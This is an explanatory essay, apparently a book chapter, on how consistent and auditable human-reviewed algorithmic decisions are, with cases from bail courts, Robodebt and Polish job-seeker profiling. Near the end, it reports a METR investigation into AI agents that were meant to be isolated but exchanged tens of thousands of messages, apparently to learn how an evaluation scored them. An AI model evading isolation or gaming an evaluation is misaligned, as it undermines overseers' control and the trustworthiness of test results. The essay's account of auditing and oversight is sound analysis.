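Human review makes final decisions more consistent only if the reviewers vary less than the system they check. Reviewers who apply the bank's policy the same way every week can reduce the variation from a language model that sometimes approves and sometimes refuses the same file. But the bank's original credit network returns practically the same 23% for the applicant every time, so any variation in her final result must come from the reviewers.

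Reviewers can disagree with each other, and one reviewer can decide the same file differently in March and in June. The bank can measure agreement between reviewers by giving them the same files and keeping them from conferring. It can also measure a reviewer's consistency over time by putting old files back in the queue under changed names, once the reviewer has had time to forget them.

### Agreement beyond chance

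The share of files on which two reviewers agree can look impressive simply because they approve nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers separately decide the same 100 loan applications, with these illustrative results:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 85 | 5 |
| First reviewer refuses | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 files. But each of them approved 90, and two people who each approved 90 files at random would agree on average on

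0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82 of the 100. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, counts only the agreement above that level. With *pₒ* for the observed agreement and *pₑ* for the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved 44% of the possible improvement on chance. The figure is so low because each reviewer refused ten applicants but only five were the same people, so each approved half of the applicants the other refused.

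Kappa also depends on how often reviewers approve files. If the two reviewers had each approved 50 files and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappas from a bank that approves nearly everyone and a bank that approves half its applicants therefore aren't directly comparable. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy either, since reviewers who make identical mistakes agree perfectly.

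### How much professionals differ without AI

Organisations tend to underestimate how much their experts disagree. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes research by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements. The median answer was 10%. Two of the three then examined an insurance company, where the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters setting payouts for identical claims.

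If 55% is the gap between two quotes as a share of their average, a typical pair might price the same policy at €7,250 and €12,750. Yes-or-no decisions hide some of this variation. Two loan reviewers who put an applicant's risk at 4% and 7% also differ by about 55%, but both would approve her under the bank's 15% limit. If they put it at 12% and 21%, the relative difference would be the same, but only the first would approve her.

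At an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions, so disagreement between judges can determine whether someone goes to jail. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that research consistently finds substantial variation between judges even in similar cases. It cites work by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, who accounted for the observable facts of each case and still found that some judges systematically imposed harsher conditions than others.

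A judge can be consistent with himself and still disagree with his colleagues. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* mentions British research by Dhami and Ayton, who found that judges relied on a few cues and applied them in a consistent order. If one judge looks first at the charge and another at the defendant's record, each may be predictable, but the defendant's result can still depend on which judge is sitting that day. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called this unwanted variability "system noise" and argued that judges should be interchangeable.

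### What review does to a fixed recommendation

Adding a reviewer to a perfectly repeatable system can only keep its consistency or reduce it. Suppose that each review independently reverses the system's yes-or-no recommendation with probability 0.1. Two passes through the process agree if neither reviewer reverses the recommendation or both do:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The system's output is the same every time, but the final decision is the same only 82% of the time.

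Reviewers override recommendations for reasons rather than at random, so their overrides partly coincide. If two reviewers each override ten of the same 100 recommendations and choose the same ten files, they agree on all 100. If their choices have no files in common, they agree on 80. If they chose at random, they would have about one file in common and agree on about 82, almost the worst possible result. The override rate is 10% in all these cases, so the bank can't use it to measure how consistent its decisions are and has to send some files through review twice.

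The same reviewers could make an unstable system's decisions more consistent. If a language model approves a borderline file in 60% of runs and refuses it in the rest, two runs agree 52% of the time. Reviewers who ignored the recommendation and each reached their usual answer with probability 0.9 would raise agreement to 82%.

### Judges who see the same score

American courts have tested on a large scale whether a shared scoring system makes officials' decisions more consistent. Many courts give judges a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation that the judge is free to reject. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), people hoped, in part, that these tools would standardise decisions.

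Kentucky made its risk assessment tool mandatory for bail decisions in 2011. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Some judges applied this default to more than 70% of such defendants and others to almost none, while the median judge applied it to 37%. In Virginia, a tool recommends alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk offenders convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The strictest judges followed that recommendation in about 20% of cases and the most lenient in almost 70%.

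Some of this spread arises because judges work in different counties and see different defendants, not because they disagree. Some judges in Virginia may have wanted to be lenient but had no treatment programme to send people to. *Judging Risk*, a legal study of Virginia's judges, found that the local supply of behavioural health services was substantially correlated with the use of alternative sentences.

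*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) largely avoids this problem. It analyses 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in one large city decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was effectively random among people arrested at the same time and place. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, much as the bank's reviewer decides from a file.

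The judges rejected 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Judges with the lowest and highest rates would disagree on at least about 25 of the same 100 cases. Sampling error accounts for some of the range, but Angelova and colleagues conclude that judges differed substantially in how readily they released people.

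The judges also differed in whom they released. Among judges with the same release rate, some had defendants who missed court or were arrested again considerably more often. Telling strict judges to release more people would therefore not have made the decisions match.

The 54% override rate suggests a limit to how consistent recommendations can make decisions. If each judge had randomly rejected 54% of recommendations to detain, two judges would have agreed on such a case only about half the time. Their actual agreement was probably higher, because they tended to make exceptions for similar defendants, such as those with fewer previous arrests.

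How often judges follow recommendations also varies from place to place. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes an experiment in which judges followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations up to 66% of the time. According to *Judging Risk*, an appeals court affirmed that the county's bail system was unconstitutional because its procedures left individual decisions arbitrary in practice.

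### The same judge at different times

A judge's decision can also depend on other cases the judge has recently heard. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how judges in the same city responded after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Among judges whose overrides were less accurate than the tool, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The more accurate judges showed no such drop. A loan reviewer who has just learned that a loan he approved ended in a large default might likewise become stricter with the next applicant.

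Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the tool more closely did not noticeably improve the decisions.

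Reviewers may also gradually lose interest in a tool. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reported that judges in Virginia appeared to use the risk scores less over time. A bank that measures agreement only in a system's first month could miss a similar decline.

### Do scores bring people closer together?

AI advice should make reviewers' decisions more alike, because it gives all reviewers the same starting point. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar effect in Virginia, where offenders whose scores just qualified them for a lighter sentence were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed the cutoff, though their risk was almost the same.

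A recommendation can affect decisions separately from the score behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that judges' decisions changed even though the tool's predictions did not. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice has a defence if that person commits another crime.

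Advice can move all reviewers in the same direction without bringing their decisions closer together. Suppose one reviewer at a bank approves 30% of a group of applicants and another approves 60%, and the bank introduces a system that recommends approving all of them. If the strict reviewer's rate rises by 20 points and the lenient one's by five, the gap between them halves to 15 points. If the lenient reviewer's rate rises by 20 points and the strict one's by five, the gap grows to 45.

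Judges' uneven responses to algorithmic recommendations have widened some racial disparities. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research from Kentucky, where a bail tool increased disparities because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites a study that traced a growing racial gap in jailing partly to differences between judges and partly to individual judges treating defendants differently. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

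In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence.

These results concern gaps between groups of defendants. To test whether a score makes judges more consistent with one another, researchers would have to compare how much judges differed before and after it was introduced. The figures for individual judges in Kentucky and Virginia have no earlier baseline, so they can't show whether the differences shrank or grew, but they do show that the differences were still very large after judges had the same tool.

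### Agreement through copying

Two reviewers can agree because they studied the file separately and reached the same conclusion, or because both accepted the AI's recommendation. Only separate study gives the bank additional evidence that the decision is right, so high agreement would not necessarily mean that review was working well.

Suppose the system is wrong about 5 of 100 files and two reviewers accept every recommendation. They agree on all 100 files, so their kappa is 1, but five of their shared answers are wrong. Now suppose two other reviewers never see the recommendations, and each is wrong about 10% of files, independently of the other. On average, both are right about 81 files and both wrong about one, so they agree on 82. Each is less accurate than the system, but only one in 82 of their shared answers is wrong, compared with one in 20 for the first pair.

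When wrong suggestions draw reviewers towards the same wrong answer, as happened to radiologists in the mammography experiment, the reviewers will agree more often. A manager who monitors only agreement would record this as an improvement.

The bank can separate the two sources of agreement by giving pairs of reviewers the same files and hiding the system's output from a random half of the pairs. If reviewers agree on 95% of files when they see the output and 80% when they don't, the shared output accounts for the 15-point difference. Relying on the output this way may be acceptable if the system is very accurate, but the bank could get the same consistency more cheaply by leaving out the reviewers.

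### Second readers and written criteria

Organisations can also increase agreement without asking anyone to defer to a machine. In *double reading*, two people assess each case separately, and a third person or a panel settles any disagreements (*adjudication*). Many European breast-screening programmes read mammograms this way.

The reviewers from the earlier calculation show how much this can help. Each departs from the usual answer with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Two of them both depart from it in 1% of cases and split in 18%, and the third reviewer settles a split wrongly one time in ten. The process as a whole therefore departs from the usual answer with probability

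0.01 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.028

Two complete passes now agree 94.6% of the time, compared with 82% for a single reviewer. The bank pays for 2.18 reviews per file instead of one.

The calculation assumes that the two readers judge independently. If both see the same recommendation and tend to accept it, the second adds little except cost. A second reader also helps less if the two trained together and learned to overlook the same things. To get the full benefit, a bank should therefore hide both the system's output and the first reader's decision from the second reader until she has recorded her own decision.

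Written criteria address the causes of disagreement. Suppose that six of the ten files that divided the two loan reviewers involve applicants who have just changed jobs. One reviewer uses the new salary, and the other waits for three months of payslips. If the bank decides that an employer's letter confirming a permanent job is enough, and both reviewers then approve all six, they agree on 96 files instead of 90. Kappa rises from 0.44 to about 0.69, provided each reviewer had originally approved three of the six. The bank would still need repayment data to find out whether the rule is a good one.

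Courts have often introduced risk scores with little guidance of this kind. *Judging Risk* notes that American criminal justice generally lacks detailed regulations on how officials should use the scores, and that Virginia's judges had received almost no training on them. In a survey, most of those judges agreed that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, but their views of the tool varied widely. One reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." The study recommends presenting scores more clearly, structuring how judges use them, and monitoring that use.

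A written rule is not enough if people have reasons to ignore it. Kentucky put its default in the statute, but after it took effect the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its earlier level. Stevenson and Doleac think incentives were part of the problem, since voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but hardly notice when a judge jails someone harmless. A loan reviewer faces a similar imbalance if his managers see every loan he approved that went unpaid but never hear about the good customers he refused.

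### When reviewers should differ

Some variation is worth keeping. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* quotes Kahneman as defining noise as "the variability where you don't want it." If one reviewer has read a letter about the applicant's new job and another has seen only the 23%, their different answers don't show that either is inconsistent, because they had different evidence. The bank can check by giving the letter to the second reviewer. If she then approves the loan too, the disagreement came from the missing letter. If she still refuses, the two disagree about how much a new job should count, and a written rule might help.

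Judges can also be consistent when they depart from a score. Judges in Virginia were systematically lenient with young offenders, whom the tool rated as high-risk, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. The tool predicted reoffending and did not account for blame. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the tool's introduction raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older ones, but full compliance with it would have raised it by 15 points. If all judges made this exception, they would override the tool often and still agree with each other.

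Most reviewers who believe they know better than the tool may be wrong. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's record with what the tool would have achieved at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse for being more lenient. They used the random differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen people to release at random.

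The other 10% did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and in similar cases, so their override rates would not have identified them. They seem to have differed in using information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

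A bank that wanted to let only its best reviewers override the system would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, and their estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to classify each one reliably. The bank may learn more from the reasons for successful overrides across all its reviewers. If applicants with a letter from a new employer repay more often than the system predicts, the bank can ask every applicant for such a letter and tell every reviewer how to weigh it. An applicant with a new job would then benefit from the letter whichever reviewer handled her file.

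## What can an auditor reconstruct from a reviewed decision?

A year after the refusal, an auditor opens the applicant's file and finds the recommendation, the reviewer's name, a time and the word "confirmed". She can conclude that someone using the reviewer's account pressed a button at 14:32. The entry doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the file for ten minutes or four seconds, whether the system displayed the letter from the applicant's new employer, or whether he opened it.

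### What a sign-off proves

Auditors call a step such as the bank's review a *control*, an activity meant to prevent or find errors. They examine its design, implementation and operating effectiveness separately. A control is well designed if it would catch the relevant errors when people carry it out as planned. It is implemented if the organisation has put it into practice. It is operating effectively if it worked throughout the period under audit, including in the cases that mattered.

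The bank's review could fail in any of these respects. If reviewers never receive documents that arrive after the application, the design is faulty, because even a diligent reviewer can't notice that the income figure is outdated. If the policy requires a review of every file but the software sends refusals after 24 hours whether or not anyone has read the file, the bank hasn't implemented its design. If reviewers read the files in March but confirmed everything unread during the December rush, the control did not operate effectively in December, and an auditor who sampled only March would miss the failure.

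A legal commentary published by Mondaq applies this distinction to AI policies, which often say that people will review the system's outputs. It warns that organisations treat a control as present because a policy describes it, as implemented because somebody has the task, and as proven because somebody ticked a box. Its questions for testing whether a review works cover what triggers it, who performs it, what information and practical authority that person has, when it happens, what evidence it leaves, how the organisation responds and whether it learns from the result. Timing matters because a review done after a refusal letter has gone out can only correct a mistake, not prevent it.

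An auditor can sometimes learn more from many sign-offs together than from one alone. If a reviewer confirmed 60 files of 40 pages each between 14:00 and 14:30, he spent an average of 30 seconds on each and cannot have read most of them in full. A longer gap doesn't show that he read carefully, because he could have spent ten minutes between two confirmations reading the file or taking a break.

In software development, the rate of sign-offs can hold steady while reviewers' attention appears to fall. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared changes to open-source AI software from 224 organisations in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in use, with changes in the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. But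 by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen to 46% of their earlier rate, and to 36% for changes made with AI. Comments are only a proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read code closely and find nothing to remark on, and Bodkin and colleagues call the drop suggestive.

### Records from purchase to consequences

An auditor needs records from well before and after the moment of confirmation to establish more than the sign-off. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out what those records should cover, modelled on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the process was proper, rather than whether the outcome was right. The official must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and must not rely on incorrect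 facts. Officials may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. A reviewer who confirmed every recommendation without reading it would have trouble meeting that rule.

Cobbe and colleagues adopt the method behind these standards but don't propose to impose the standards themselves on private companies. The method treats a decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and continues into the consequences. Courts can apply it largely without explanations of how a model works. To find out whether the bank's system used postcodes, for example, the auditor can read the list of inputs and the record of who chose them, instead of relying on an explanation that may be unfaithful. However, a model can pick up the same information through *proxies*, other inputs that correlate with the postcode, so she would also need to compare the outcomes for different areas.

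The table follows the stages in their framework and applies them to the loan.

| Stage | Records | What the auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Contract, specification, purpose of the system, impact assessment | Whether the bank could demand information from the software company, and whether anyone had considered the effect of postcodes |
| Model building | Sources of the data, treatment of missing values, choice of inputs, test results | Who decided to include the postcode, and why |
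| Deployment | Staff training, operating procedures, technical set-up | Whether the reviewer had learned when to distrust an estimate |
| Use | Inputs, outputs, information on the screen, entries typed by hand, the reviewer's actions | What the reviewer had in front of him when he confirmed |
| Consequences | Notice to the applicant, follow-up actions, checks on past decisions | What the bank told her, and whether the refusal affected her other accounts |
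| Investigation | Earlier audits, corrections, disclosures, access to the records | Whether somebody had already reported the problem |

Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what actually happens during the decision itself. Written procedures and specifications tend to differ from daily practice. A manual that requires reviewers to open every attachment proves only that the bank gave the instruction. The auditor also needs a log of the attachments the reviewer opened. The bank may lack such a log even if it has nothing to hide. Cobbe and colleagues call it *unwitting opacity* when the people responsible don't think to record how their organisation works, perhaps because they don't realise anyone will need to know.

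If the bank tried to record everything by filming 40 reviewers' screens for seven hours a day, it would collect 280 hours of video daily. The video would contain many customers' financial details, and the auditor could easily miss the one minute she needs. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are relevant to the people who may demand an account, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to them. They also recommend making sure in advance that suppliers can be compelled to provide information. They cite an Australian who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because it came from a third party and was protected intellectual property.

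How much auditors can test also depends on their access to the system. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) describes seven levels of access. At the lowest, *process access*, auditors can't query the algorithm and rely on checklists about how its developers built it. With *model access*, they can submit invented cases, so they could change a postcode and compare the results. Further levels add the real inputs, the real outcomes, the ability to retrain the model with other parameters, and knowledge of its training objective. *White-box* access covers everything, including the architecture.

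The bank's auditor would need the real outcomes to check whether about 23% of applicants with a 23% estimate defaulted. But even white-box access wouldn't show her what the reviewer did, because all seven levels of access concern the algorithm and its data, so she could fully understand the recommendation and still be unable to explain the decision.

### A calculation that anyone could repeat

Complete records of a calculation don't make the resulting decision sound. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS describes, the government compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax office data and sent debt notices where the two didn't match. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year. The scheme averaged that income across the fortnights, which assumed that people had earned the same amount in each one.

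Suppose a man earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost his job, and truthfully declared no income while he received benefits for the other half. His annual income was A$13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so he seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. An auditor who reran this calculation would get the same debt every time. She would discover the mistake only by asking whether an annual average can show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, or by obtaining his payslips.

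The scheme made this mistake on a large scale. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Staff worked to volume targets. A log of their approvals could have shown that each notice had gone through review, but the approvals would not have supplied the missing evidence about fortnightly income.

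### One override in a hundred

Poland's system for job seekers recorded what the computer calculated and whether the clerk agreed. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the system used 24 data points to assign each person to one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. *Poland* also cites early statistics showing that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases.

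An override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers override a share *r*, then

share of errors corrected ≤ r / e

If the Polish system had assigned 10% of job seekers to the wrong profile, clerks who overrode 1% of its decisions would have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. A 1% override rate would be reassuring only if the system were wrong in about 1% of cases or fewer.

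The rate didn't show why clerks agreed with the computer. AlgorithmWatch reports that they were short of time and feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. A clerk who accepted the result would have left the same entry in either kind of office.

Clerks also influenced the result before the system calculated it. During the interview, job seekers answered an open question about their main obstacle to finding work, and the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could in principle choose a different option, and the log would show an accepted recommendation with no override. To detect this, an auditor would need a record of the job seeker's original answer.

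The stakes were highest in the third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, because local job centres offered them little in practice. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, 33% of the unemployed were in this profile, compared with 65% in the second and 2% in the first. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, also found that profiling deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal, so errors could not come to light through appeals either.

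Outsiders eventually learned a lot about the system, mostly from its rules rather than from the clerks' decisions. The digital rights group Panoptykon obtained the interview questions and the scoring rules through freedom of information law and, in one dispute, by going to court. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

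The system lost in court for a different reason. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal noted that the statute left the labour minister to determine by regulation how offices would set a profile. According to AlgorithmWatch, the court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in the law itself which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. An auditor who checked only whether clerks completed each step would have had no reason to raise this objection or the discriminatory scoring.

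### What appeals and official audits leave out

Reversals on appeal are evidence of errors, but they are easy to misread. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used the tool to override doctors' judgement and refuse to pay for care. They claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, the court allowed the claims for breach of contract and good faith to go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

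If the alleged figures applied to 100,000 denials, patients would have appealed 200 and won 180. Those 180 denials were probably errors, but nobody has checked the 99,800 denials that patients didn't appeal. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to nearly 100%, if all were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials, but very ill people may give up even when they are right.

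A US Senate subcommittee that examined insurers' internal documents reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. That increase justifies an investigation, but it can't show which denials were wrong or how the tool and the human reviewers contributed to them. To find out, an auditor would have to draw a random sample of denials and reconstruct each one.

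New York City law requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This test is useful for finding patterns, but the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct why any one candidate was rejected.

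In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Because two sets of officials can reach very different results from much the same evidence, a bank that wants to know how auditable its decisions are should have at least two auditors examine some of the same files.

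### How to measure auditability

None of these inquiries was designed to measure how often an independent auditor can reconstruct an individual AI-assisted decision. Cobbe and colleagues, and Akula and Garibay, propose what auditors should see but don't test whether auditors can reconstruct decisions from it. A bank could measure this by drawing a random sample of its decisions, giving the records to someone who took no part in making those decisions, and counting how many that person can reconstruct.

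A bank that reports how often its decisions can be reconstructed would have to define beforehand what counts as success. Suppose an auditor examines 300 files. She reproduces the system's output in 291 of them (97%), establishes what the reviewer saw in 240 (80%), and finds a reason for the final decision that fits the other records in 150 (50%). If the bank published only the 97%, readers would learn how well its software stores data but nothing about the review.

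The auditor can also miss faults, so the bank should test her with planted ones. It could copy 50 faultless files and plant one fault in each, such as a missing explanation, the wrong model version or an altered confirmation time. If she catches 40 of the 50, her detection rate is 80%. Suppose she then reports faults in 12 of the 300 real files, or 4%. Dividing 4% by 0.8 corrects for the faults she probably missed and gives an estimated fault rate of 5%. The estimate holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones.

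Auditors should separately measure how long each file takes to reconstruct. At 40 minutes each, 300 files take 200 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. At four hours each, they take 1,200 hours, and the bank will be tempted to cut the sample. Records that take days to piece together also help an individual applicant very little, because no one will do that work for a €12,000 loan.

Override rates, which managers already have, can help an auditor decide which files to examine. A sudden fall from 5% to 1% could mean that the system has improved, that the bank has raised its targets or that a new screen has made overriding harder. The auditor can compare files from just before and just after the change. Setting a target for the override rate would ruin it as evidence, because reviewers could meet the target by overriding a few harmless cases.

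A test of the AI and its human reviewers together would include the rule that decides which cases people see. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for AI agents. It searches for the rule that meets a chosen reliability target with the least human review, then checks that rule on cases that weren't used to choose it. In one example, agents answered questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

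For 1,000 cases, that difference means 96 more reviews. A buyer who compared only the two systems' accuracy would not have expected it. But the method measures only whether the decisions are reliable, and a reliable decision can still leave too few records for anyone to reconstruct it.

### How many files to sample

Suppose that the auditor reconstructs all 300 files without a single failure. That doesn't prove that every decision at the bank is auditable, just as a few identical runs don't prove that a model always gives the same answer. If 1% of all files would fail, the probability that 300 random ones all succeed is

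0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If an auditor checks a sample of 300 files and finds no failures, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce at least one failure in roughly 95% of such samples. Dividing 3 by the number of files approximates this upper limit (3 ÷ 300 = 1%). With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

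The same arithmetic shows how many audits are necessary to discover a problem. To find at least one failure with probability *d* when a share *f* of cases would fail, the auditor needs

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

cases, rounded up. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 random audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of cases would fail. If only 5% would, the number rises to 90. A small sample can therefore expose a general breakdown but will often miss a rare fault, and for rare faults they recommend looking where there are signs of trouble.

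The limit of 1% applies to the bank's decisions overall. Suppose 5% of applicants are self-employed. A random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and 15 successes rule out only failure rates above 18% for that group. If the auditor worries about the self-employed, she has to draw a separate sample from their files. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every failure. If she detects only half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 supports a limit of about 2%.

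The auditor must choose the files herself, at random and from a complete list. The formula doesn't apply, however large the sample, if the bank selects the files or if the list omits applications that the bank's software refused without a review.

### Messages between agents

Auditors can sample loan files because each decision has one. When many AI agents work together, an investigator may first have to find out which of them took part. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of a July incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the incident.

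An investigator who had only the description of the set-up would have concluded that the agents could not cooperate, but the stored messages showed that they could. This illustrates why Cobbe and colleagues want records of what happened rather than of what should have happened. METR also used the evidence to assess the agents' motives, and judged that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. That judgement is less certain than the count of messages, because what a model writes can leave out what influenced it.

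At 30 seconds per message or file, one person would need more than 580 hours to read 70,000 of them. Investigators of such incidents will therefore have to use software to search and sort the material, then check by hand a random sample of what the software set aside.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Records can show what a team approved without showing whether anyone on the team understood it. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly with *comprehension audits*, in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to independent auditors. They designed the method for the companies developing the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the new code.

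The auditors first learn how the company's systems work and follow its projects. They then choose a *contribution*, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to the way the company trains a model. They choose some at random and others because of signs that people have paid little attention. The team learns of the audit only shortly before the meeting, so that nobody has time to catch up.

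The meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions, and they must disclose anything they learned only after the contribution was made. For each important aspect, at least one team member must have an adequate answer.

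The team must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the software and the process that led to it, but needs only good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field generally understands.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing the gap. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal ones, until the auditors verify that people understand it. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier versions. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

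### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues say the audits require only the kind of understanding that researchers had of their own work before AI took over much of it. This makes the audits feasible even though nobody fully understands deep learning, but it also limits them. The team behind a credit model could pass without being able to explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

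A team might also cram, or read out answers that an AI system had prepared. Short notice, follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers should make this harder. Auditors may have reasons to be lenient, especially if they depend on the company for fees or continued access. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest remedy is mandatory external audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. They concede that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and that there are few leading AI companies to hire them.

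Companies might also use the audits to find scapegoats. Bodkin and colleagues refer to Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. Bodkin and colleagues want to rule out disciplinary measures and make the team responsible as a group. It is hard to predict whether a company would keep to that after a failed audit delayed an important product. The same commercial pressure could lead companies to weaken the audits, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer an obligation that applies to all competitors.

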